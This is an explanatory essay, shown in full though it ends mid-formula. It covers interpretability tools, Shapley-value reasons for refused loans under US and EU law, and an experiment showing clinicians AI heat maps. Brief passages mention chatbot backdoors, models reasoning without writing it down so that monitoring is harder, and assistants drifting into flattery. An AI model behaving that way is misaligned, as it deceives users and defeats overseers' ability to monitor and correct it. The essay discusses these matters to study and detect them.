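# Interpretability tools in use: explanation, security, drift detection and training compared

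## Four uses and the tools they share

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that studies why a model produces its outputs. To build a modern model, engineers choose a training procedure and a large set of examples, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are good enough. The finished model can work very well even if its makers can't tell which parts of an input mattered or what the numbers it computes along the way stand for. An interpretability tool is a method that shows which inputs, internal states or training examples a model's behaviour depends on.

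In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish three threads of interpretability research. Much early work relied on models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. Once large neural networks became dominant, researchers tried to explain why a network had made a particular decision. In a newer thread, mechanistic interpretability, they study how a network solves a whole class of problems. Tools from all three threads now serve four practical purposes: explaining decisions, supporting security, detecting drift and improving training.

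### One bank, four uses

Imagine a bank that uses a very small neural network to score card payments for fraud. The network takes in the payment's amount, its distance from the cardholder's home and the hour, computes three numbers in a middle layer, and combines those into a score between 0 and 1. The bank blocks any payment that scores above 0.8.

Explainability is the use of interpretability tools to give people reasons for a model's decision, such as why it blocked a customer's payment as suspected fraud. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, also use fraud as their example. They argue that people need to know the factors behind the flag and the model's confidence in it, not just a yes or no. They also describe how explanations fail when engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables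 and believe they have been transparent, while the person who must act on the prediction wants to know how it would change under some feasible intervention.

Security means catching attacks and misuse. A thief with stolen card numbers may try small purchases near the owners' homes until he learns what gets through, and the bank wants to detect this. With a chatbot, the attacker may be a user who wants help with a crime, or someone who tampered with the model earlier and planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour.

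Models also become less reliable over time. When half the bank's customers go on holiday in August, the distances jump. This is data drift, a change in the inputs a model receives after deployment. If thieves switch from large purchases far away to small ones nearby, a payment that used to be innocent is now suspect. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Language models can also show behavioural drift, where the model itself starts to act differently during a long conversation or because of further training, as when an assistant grows steadily more flattering.

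Training improvement means making the next version of the network better. For example, a clerk may have marked a few dozen honest holiday purchases as fraud, which taught the network to treat distance as a sign of fraud. A tool that finds those records lets the bank correct them and retrain.

### What the tools read

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. If the petrol station payment scores 0.9 and the average payment scores 0.1, an attribution might divide the difference of 0.8 into 0.5 for distance, 0.2 for the amount and 0.1 for the hour. There are many ways to calculate these contributions. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Other methods alter an input and measure how the output changes, or calculate how steeply the output responds to a tiny change. Lee, Cho and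 colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of nearly 70 works on language models, warn that altering inputs can take a lot of computation and can produce unnatural inputs. The model's response to a payment that could never occur may reveal little about how it handles real payments.

Other tools show what happens inside a network. A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer while processing an input. The fraud network has three in its middle layer, say 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, while a large language model has thousands per layer for every word or piece of a word.

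A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a network's activations. To build one for "this cardholder is travelling", the bank collects activations from payments by known travellers and from payments by people at home, averages each group, and takes the direction from one average to the other. It then classifies a new payment by which average its activations are closer to along that direction. More elaborate probes learn a dividing line or curve from the examples. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the network has to compute the activations anyway. According to Lee and colleagues, probes often generalise poorly to tasks and datasets other than those they learned from.

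Adding the same direction to a model's activations can change the model's behaviour, and a direction used this way is called a steering vector. If the bank adds the "travelling" direction while the network is running and the fraud score drops, the network evidently uses that direction. In language models, researchers have found directions, called persona vectors, for character traits such as flattery.

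Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, don't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. They rewrite activations as a sum of a few components from a large learned set, and researchers name each component by looking at the inputs that activate it, such as airport shops or taxis after midnight. The usual argument for using them instead of single neurons is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now disputes this, and holds that most neurons in the larger language models have one central concept each. The blogger thezvi reviewed the reactions in *I Can See Everything* and called the claim an important update that enthusiasts had oversold. If Cammarata is right, one of the main reasons for preferring sparse autoencoders to neurons is weaker. Their practical record was already mixed. According to the blog post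 *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers who tried to use such maps of components for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally failed to beat simpler methods.

Another tool for language models is the natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful text.

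An influence function estimates how a model's loss, the measure of its error, would change if one training example were removed or weighted differently. It does this without retraining the model. With one, the bank might trace the blocked payment to the clerk's mislabelled holiday purchases. Lee and colleagues report a dispute about how well influence functions work on large language models, because the mathematics assumes a simple, bowl-shaped error surface that such models rarely have. Outsiders also lack the training data, because companies do not publish it.

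### What each use demands

The tools overlap heavily between the uses. The conditions under which they have to work do not.

| Use | Who acts on the result | How fast | Known right answer? | Is someone trying to defeat the tool? | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The person affected, or an expert who must decide whether to follow the model | Seconds to weeks | Rarely: there is no record of the model's true reasons | Seldom, though a firm may prefer a convenient reason | The bare prediction, or a model simple enough to read |
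| Security | Automatic filters, then human reviewers | Under a second for live traffic, days or weeks for an audit | For known attacks yes, for new ones no | Yes | A classifier or second model that reads only inputs and outputs |
| Drift detection | The team that runs the model | Hours to weeks | Yes, but often late | Usually not | Direct tracking of inputs, outputs and error rates |
| Training improvement | The developers | Days to months | Usually: performance on data kept out of training | No person, but training can teach a model to satisfy the tool and miss its purpose | Simple data filters, ordinary fine-tuning, or more data |

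The column on right answers matters most. A bank eventually learns whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can count how often its alarms were right. Explanations can't be checked against known outcomes in this way. The test for them is faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and checking it requires an experiment on the model.

A probe can detect something reliably and still give a false explanation of the network's output. Suppose the fraud network's third activation tracks whether the cardholder is travelling, but the final step gives that number no weight. A probe on it could pick out travellers nearly every time, and the bank could safely use it to decide whom to text before blocking a card. But it would be untrue to tell a customer that the bank blocked her payment because she was travelling, since her score stays at 0.9 when the third activation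 is set to zero. Sharkey and colleagues list this general problem among their open problems. Probes detect correlations in activations, which need not be the variables that drive the output. Conversely, when the network gives a thief's payment a score of 0.1, a perfectly faithful account of how it computed that score won't alert anyone to the fraud.

Alarms check so many cases that even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the bank processes a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its alarm catches 99 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments. The alarm then raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and just under 1% of its flags are real fraud. The bank could tolerate a much higher error rate in an explanation that one customer reads once. Thieves also adapt, so an alarm's score on last month's attacks is an optimistic estimate of how well it will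 detect next month's.

Drift detection usually involves no adversary, but the team has to wait to learn whether the model's predictions were correct. Cardholders, for example, may not report a theft until their statement arrives. In the meantime, the team can monitor the inputs or which features the model relies on, but both change constantly for harmless reasons, such as seasonal spending in August.

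Baselines can also change. The obvious alternative to using a probe on a language model is to read what the model writes, including its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects this baseline to get weaker because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

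For explanations, the more interesting limit is the ceiling on how much they can help. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, observes that a typical explanation is a function of the model and its input, so it contains no information that an ideally rational reader of the same case could not already have extracted. It can only help real people extract more of that information. Before testing an explanation on people, researchers should therefore work out how much better the ideal reader would do after seeing the case than when knowing only the general odds. If the difference is small, the task cannot show whether the explanation helps.

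### The actionability standard

A lot of interpretability research is never put to use. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging the field by whether it is. They call work actionable if its insights guide people to actions they would not otherwise have taken, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability, such as accuracy, safety or better-placed trust. They grade work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" at the bottom to full implementation details at the top. Validation is the evidence that the action helps.

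The finding that the fraud network relies heavily on distance would rank low on both concreteness and validation. An instruction to relabel forty specific purchases and retrain is concrete, and it becomes validated once the bank has retrained and counted fewer honest customers among those it blocks. Orgad and colleagues want that count compared with the results of ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They call comparing interpretability tools only with each other "grading on a curve". They also ask that an intervention leave the model's other abilities intact and that the result hold up in other models and settings. For explanations, they want studies of whether people make better decisions with them, and they treat understandability and faithfulness as independent properties.

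Orgad and colleagues give incentives as the first reason so much work falls short. Journals and conferences accept papers for a novel method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Interpretability also has few of the benchmarks that most of machine learning uses to test new methods. As a result, researchers study small models on simplified tasks, often predicting a single next word, and many never say what anyone should do with the finding. Belinkov, who has himself edited sensitive information out of language models, concedes the point about simple tasks and small models in his talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*. The tools are also hard to deploy because few outsiders have the expertise to use them, and most need direct access to a model's internals, which the owners of the most powerful models keep private. The owners have that access, which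 is probably why so much of the applied work on language models comes from them.

Little data supports this diagnosis. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as insufficiently actionable. Counting a paper on one reviewer's judgment may overstate the problem, but these authors had chosen a workshop on this subject, so the share in the field at large could well be higher. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 citation study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas, and seldom credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

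Orgad and colleagues hold that the main thing missing is evaluation criteria, not new methods. But they also report the results of AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models. These results suggest that, for steering at least, the problem is the methods themselves, and better criteria will not fix them.

Hullman, by contrast, objects that the standard is too loose. A "concrete task" is ambiguous unless it specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the user, the information the user sees and the rule that scores the outcome. Researchers often give study participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the results by another, which makes a poor result hard to interpret. Her demand seems right and is compatible with the proposal, since it makes the validation scale harder to satisfy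 by accident.

Others doubt that usefulness is the right test. In an essay defending curiosity, David Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues discuss the essay and accept much of its argument, and their own examples support it. In 2021, for example, Geva and colleagues found that certain layers of a language model act as a store of keys and values. They recommended no action, but later researchers used the finding to build methods for editing a model's stored facts. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), likewise prefers to assess individual claims rather than dismiss whole areas.

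Two of the largest industrial teams have nonetheless moved towards practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly, using test tasks to measure progress. A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Neither announcement shows that the tools work better than other methods. Orgad and colleagues accept that people whose priority is building better models will want decisive proof that an interpretability method beats the alternatives for little extra effort, and that many lines of research don't have such proof yet.

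## Giving reasons for a refused loan

Lenders in the United States and the European Union must be able to tell applicants why they refused them credit. A traditional scorecard makes this easy because each entry in the credit record earns a fixed number of points, and anyone can see which entries earned too few. But some lenders now use gradient-boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. In such a model, the effect of a high card balance can depend on payment history, the age of the accounts and many other factors, so there is no table of points. To explain refusals based on these models, lenders and their software suppliers have turned to feature attribution, often using the Shapley value.

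### From a score to a reason

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a lender's model scores applicants only on income and debt. The lender refuses everyone who scores below 620, and Marta scores 530. The average score among all applicants is 600, so the lender has to explain why she scored 70 points below average.

The lender first works out what score to expect from part of the applicant's record. For her income alone, it keeps her income fixed, fills in every other applicant's debt in turn, and averages the scores, which gives 580. Doing the same for her debt, with the other applicants' incomes filled in, gives 570. With both her income and her debt, the model returns her actual score of 530.

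The effect of her income depends on whether the lender learns it before or after her debt. If the lender learns it first, the expected score falls 20 points, from 600 to 580. If the lender learns it second, the score falls 40 points, from 570 to 530. The Shapley value of income is the average of these two changes, −30. Debt lowers the score by 30 points when it comes first and 50 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is −40, and the lender would give debt as the main reason.

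For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the expected score when the lender knows only the features in the set S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The sum runs over every set that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. With two features, each fraction is one half.

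The values always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average. Here, −30 and −40 add up to −70, the difference between the applicant's 530 and the average of 600. This property, called additivity, holds because the steps in any single ordering lead from the average to the applicant's score. Lenders like it because it accounts for the whole shortfall and counts no part twice.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 30 features give more than a billion sets. Grouping the features is one way to reduce the computation. Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo did this in a procedure for writing refusal notices, for which the bank later filed a patent application. They combined related features into factors a customer would recognise, such as credit history, and reported the factors with the largest Shapley values.

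### Who the applicant is compared with

Now suppose the lender compares Marta only with the people it approved. Their average score is 650. Her income combined with their debts gives 590, and her debt combined with their incomes gives 610.

| Comparison group | Group average | Her income only | Her debt only | Both | Income's value | Debt's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 600 | 580 | 570 | 530 | −30 | −40 |
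| Approved applicants | 650 | 590 | 610 | 530 | −70 | −50 |

The main reason is now income, although neither the model nor Marta has changed. Approved applicants differ from the rest more in income than in debt, so her income looks worse compared with theirs. Both sets of numbers are correct, because each divides up the gap between Marta and a different comparison group.

The main reason given for refusing a loan can depend on which approved applicants the refused applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated 300,000 credit records in each of five runs, trained a gradient-boosted model, and set it to refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals per run by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They did this twice, first with 50 people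 drawn at random and then with the 50 most similar to the applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted both records into the same final branch. The main reason differed between the two versions for 32% of refusals.

Errors in the model mattered much less. Explaining the same refusals with the true formula behind the simulated defaults, instead of the model, changed the leading reason for only about 7% of them. Refitting the model with different software changed it for 3 to 6%.

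They also describe one applicant, chosen because the switch was extreme. This person had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their card limit. The contributions are in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, and the total gap of about 1.76 means the applicant's odds were nearly six times as high as the comparison group's. Against the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 and card borrowing −0.07. (One contribution can exceed the total because others offset it.) Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but on average they used only 27% of their limits. Against that group, card borrowing contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61.

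When the applicant was compared with the random group, the second-largest reason for refusal was the age of the credit file, at 0.40, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulated formula assigns lower risk to new files when card use is high, so the attribution is right about the model. But a notice listing two reasons would have given the applicant's very long credit history as one of them.

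These refusals are simulated. Sudjianto and Burakov also analysed 9,443 real credit records released by the scoring company FICO, but those records don't include the reasons lenders gave. We still don't know how often real notices would change with the comparison group.

### What the law requires

US law leaves the choice of comparison largely to the lender. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) review the official interpretation of these duties in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have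 to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Lenders don't have to use any particular method to choose the reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. These are close to the two comparisons that gave Marta different answers. With two features the lender would list both, but with thirty features and room for about four reasons, the choice of group determines which ones the lender leaves out.

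*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says that lenders using complex algorithms, including machine learning, must give applicants accurate reasons just as other lenders must. The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025 and a related 2023 circular the same year. The circulars only clarified a duty that comes from the statute and the regulation, which both remain in force. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its results alone, but kept the notice requirement. A US lender with an opaque model must therefore still give accurate reasons.

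European law requires a fuller explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The case, C-203/22, reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell him to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not create a blanket exemption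 for such information.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision.

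It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply to credit decisions. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which moved the main obligations for credit-assessment systems to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading, the right is already in force. But the rules defining a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that the right covers no credit systems until December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. For now, C-203/22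 gives a refused European applicant a stronger legal basis.

### Why attributions disagree

Even with the same comparison group, the reasons given for a refusal can depend on the attribution method, because different methods can rank the same features differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared several popular methods on a credit dataset and others, and found that they often gave different answers about which features mattered most. Practitioners who saw such conflicts tended to rely on a favourite method.

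Testing which explanation is more faithful to the model may not settle the disagreement, because Shanklin and colleagues show that the tests also conflict. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays about the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the output falls sharply.

Suppose a model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score for a late payment, a debt-collection entry or both, and 3 points for frequent credit applications. An applicant with all three scores 7. The late payment rates higher than the frequent applications on sufficiency, because it preserves 4 of the 7 points on its own, while the applications preserve only 3. Comprehensiveness reverses the ranking, because removing the late payment changes nothing when the collection entry still triggers the penalty,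 while removing the frequent applications lowers the score by 3.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither test is wrong. "The late payment was the reason" can mean that the late payment was enough to produce the penalty or that the penalty depended on it, and a general requirement of faithfulness doesn't specify which. Someone has to decide what a reason in a refusal notice means before anyone can check whether it is true. This seems right, and it means an auditor can learn little from a lender's high faithfulness score unless the lender also says which test it used and why.

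Correlated features cause a different problem. There are two reasonable ways to define the expected score when the lender knows only part of a record. In Marta's case the lender used one of them, combining her income with everyone else's debts. Some of these combinations describe no real person. For example, card utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so swapping the balance alone produces a record whose utilisation doesn't match its balance and limit. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by swapping balance, limit and utilisation together, but the result then doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

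The other definition averages only over people whose known features match the applicant's. It therefore uses combinations of features that do occur, but it also gives features credit for what they reveal about other features. In the simulation, people under financial stress tended both to miss payments and to have more of their instalment loans outstanding. Sudjianto and Burakov recalculated the true default risk with instalment debt removed from the formula, so that a perfect model would ignore it. The average Shapley value of instalment debt among refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. A lender using this definition could name a factor that its model never used, which Regulation B forbids.

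Overlap between factors also distorts the ranking. If a record lists one missed payment under two names, the Shapley value splits the payment's weight between them, and an unrelated factor with little more than half that weight ranks first. Grouping the two entries fixes this, but someone has to notice that they describe the same payment.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Someone might want to use a feature's attribution to predict how a model will respond to a small change in that feature, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower Marta's score. No rule for making this prediction from the attribution alone can guarantee better results than random guessing.

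The proof assumes that the attributions add up to the gap and that they are linear, meaning that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Shapley values satisfy both conditions. The proof also assumes that the model comes from a class whose outputs can vary freely between the applicant's record and the records used for comparison.

An attribution does not show whether a small change in a feature would raise or lower the applicant's score. Suppose a model uses only income, and the score is 530 at the applicant's income of €30,000 and 650 at the comparison income of €50,000. Attributions must add up to the difference between the two scores, so income's attribution is −120. Between the two incomes, the score might rise steadily by 6 points for every extra €1,000, or it might fall to 520 at €32,000 before rising. An extra €2,000 would help the applicant in the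 first case and hurt in the second, but the attribution would be the same.

The theorem limits what an attribution can guarantee, but it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. A lender can also avoid this limit by restricting the model. If training ensures that the score never falls as income rises, the lender can tell an applicant that more income won't hurt without relying on an attribution. The theorem also doesn't invalidate Shapley values as a way to divide the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among the inputs. The mistake is to treat that division as a forecast of what would happen if the applicant changed something.

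Attributions can mislead through honest error, but a lender can also make them misleading on purpose by choosing or building a model, method or comparison that hides an embarrassing reason for refusing a loan.

### A reason is not advice

Someone with access to the model can skip the attribution and instead change the applicant's record to see whether the decision changes. This produces a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different in the record to change the decision, such as "With €4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such statements in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing the model. The Court of Justice described much the same thing when it remarked on different data leading to a different result.

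The main reason for a refusal can differ from the counterfactual, the change that would reverse it. When Marta is compared with approved applicants, the main reason for her refusal is her income. But if the lender rescores her with an approved applicant's income and her own debt, her score averages 610, so she would typically still fall short of the 620 she needs. With an approved applicant's debt and her own income, it averages 590.

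Shanklin and colleagues give a case where the listed reasons leave out the most useful change. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and frequent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the combined effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and frequent applications. Yet lowering card use alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the card figure was an error in the file, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

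They don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by how much changing each one alone would affect the decision. If either of two entries is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give both entries zero and leave the penalty without a reason.

Usually many different counterfactual changes would lead to approval, and someone has to choose which to mention. Some are impossible, such as having opened an account ten years earlier. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that counterfactual explanations also assume that the applicant can make the suggested change without affecting the rest of her record, and that the model will stay the same until she reapplies. If Marta pays off a card and closes it, her debt falls, but so does her total credit limit, and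 her utilisation on the remaining cards may look worse.

A refused applicant arguably needs both the reason for the refusal and a counterfactual, meaning a change that would have led to approval. The reason lets her check whether the lender relied on wrong data or on something it had no right to consider. The counterfactual shows her what to do next. In US notices, one short list of factors has to serve several purposes, including discouraging discrimination and helping people correct errors or improve their applications.

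### Simpler models and fixed comparison groups

Some researchers, most prominently Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, prefer to avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Her team entered a 2018 FICO competition to explain opaque credit models, but submitted a transparent model instead, which performed about as well as the opaque ones. The competition used one modest dataset, and lenders with far more data may gain more from complex models. Traditional scorecards do lose information. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a scorecard gives 85% card utilisation the same value whether the borrower has a clean fifteen-year credit history or a two-year history with recent late payments.

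A lender that can use a purely additive model avoids several of these difficulties. Each feature contributes the same points whatever the values of the others, so the order in which features are considered doesn't change the answer, and there are no combined effects to divide. If the lender compares points directly, a feature that contributes none can never appear as a reason.

The main reason also depends on the comparison group. Suppose Marta earns 20 points for income and 25 for debt on such a scorecard, while all applicants average 35 and 50, and approved applicants average 60 and 55. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 15 on income and 25 on debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with approved applicants, she falls short by 40 on income and 30 on debt, so the main reason switches again, to income.

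The lender could therefore fix the comparison group in advance and disclose it. Shanklin and colleagues make a good case for using people close to the passing score. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and an applicant learns more about where she fell short from people who barely qualified than from those who qualified easily. The first example in the official interpretation also uses this group. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this choice, though their illustration uses an imaginary applicant at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

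Sudjianto and Burakov's two comparison groups both consisted of people who had just passed, yet they led to different reasons for a third of refusals. A lender that compares refused applicants with people who just passed therefore also has to state how it picks those people. It has to keep the group fixed or announce each change, because the set of people who just pass changes whenever the model does. Of the people who had just passed under one model, 87% also passed under a second, refitted with different software, and only 78 to 82% under a third.

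Fixing and publishing the group stops a lender from trying several groups and reporting whichever gives the most convenient answer. It also lets an auditor with access to the model recompute the reason given in any notice. This puts little burden on the lender, which can describe the group without revealing how the model works. It doesn't prove, however, that the stated reason is the right one.

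## Showing explanations to doctors

Unlike a loan applicant, who reads the explanation after the lender has decided, a doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model still has to make the decision and can overrule the model. An explanation might help the doctor judge whether that particular diagnosis is sound. For example, the doctor can follow a pneumonia prediction based on cloudy lung tissue and ignore one based on the patient's ribs. American regulators have encouraged this hope. Malcom and Smith point out in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the Food and Drug Administration, in its guidance, asks developers to make a model's logic open to review by clinicians.

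### The JAMA experiment

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the idea in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine short written cases, with test results and a chest X-ray, about patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model.

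Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is associated with age but is not a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction.

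Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate, mostly because they diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. The heat maps made a difference of 2.2 points. If three of the six AI cases used a biased model, each group gave about 2,000 answers on those cases, and chance could produce a gap of about 3 points. The true margin is probably wider, since answers from the same clinician tend to be right or wrong together. The heat maps may therefore have recovered a few points of accuracy or none, but they clearly did not reverse the loss.

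The explanations could have given only limited help, even to a doctor who read them perfectly. A heat map centred on the bones shows that the model had a bad reason for its prediction, but the patient may have pneumonia anyway. The doctor's best response is to ignore the prediction and diagnose the patient unaided, which would only bring accuracy back to 73%.

### What a heat map leaves out

Heat maps are the most common kind of explanation shown to doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, was the most common and appeared in 20 of them. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small pattern detectors. By the last convolutional layer, the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid, often 7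 by 7, and each detector has one activation per grid cell.

Grad-CAM first calculates how steeply the pneumonia score rises when a detector's activations rise, averaged over the grid. This gives detector k a weight, wₖ. The brightness of cell x is then

L(x) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(x))

where Aₖ(x) is the detector's activation in that cell. Software stretches the grid over the original image and colours it in.

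Suppose a network has two detectors, one for cloudy tissue with a weight of 1 and one for thin bone with a weight of 2. In one patient's X-ray, a cell over the lower lung has a cloudiness of 0.8 and no thin bone, so its brightness is 0.8. In another patient's X-ray, the same cell has no cloudiness and a thin-bone activation of 0.4, which also gives a brightness of 0.8. The two cells look identical, although the first prediction is based on a sign of pneumonia and the second on the patient's age. Ribs cross the lungs in a chest X-ray, so a doctor would probably find both heat maps reassuring.

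Summing over detectors discards the information. Cutting off negative values loses more, because it removes evidence against the diagnosis from the picture. Other methods, such as occlusion, share the basic problem. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls, which shows that something in the patch mattered but not what it was. Orgad and colleagues also object that pixels don't show whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a radiologist needs to know.

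### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers measure success in at least three ways and often fail to distinguish them. Trust is how much clinicians say they would rely on the model. Agreement is how often clinicians' final answers match the model's. Joint accuracy is how often clinicians are right after seeing the model's advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviews many studies of AI advice to clinicians, but only five of those studies measured all three.

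The differences matter because doctors can agree with a model more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. Each time a doctor rejects its advice, her answer is wrong if the case is one of those 80 and right if it is one of the other 20.

| What the doctor sees | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Joint accuracy |
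|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 72 | 12 | 84% | 80% |
| Prediction with a persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 96% | 80% |
| Prediction with an explanation that exposes errors | 78 | 6 | 84% | 92% |

With the persuasive explanation, the doctor corrects six wrong answers but gets six others wrong that would have been right, so diagnoses are no better overall. The doctor now follows the model almost every time and would probably report more trust in a survey. The explanation that exposes errors raises accuracy by 12 points without changing how often the doctor agrees with the model.

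Even a rise in accuracy can mislead. Let c be the share of cases in which the model is right, a the share of correct advice that doctors accept, and b the share of wrong advice that they accept. Joint accuracy is then

c·a + (1 − c)(1 − b)

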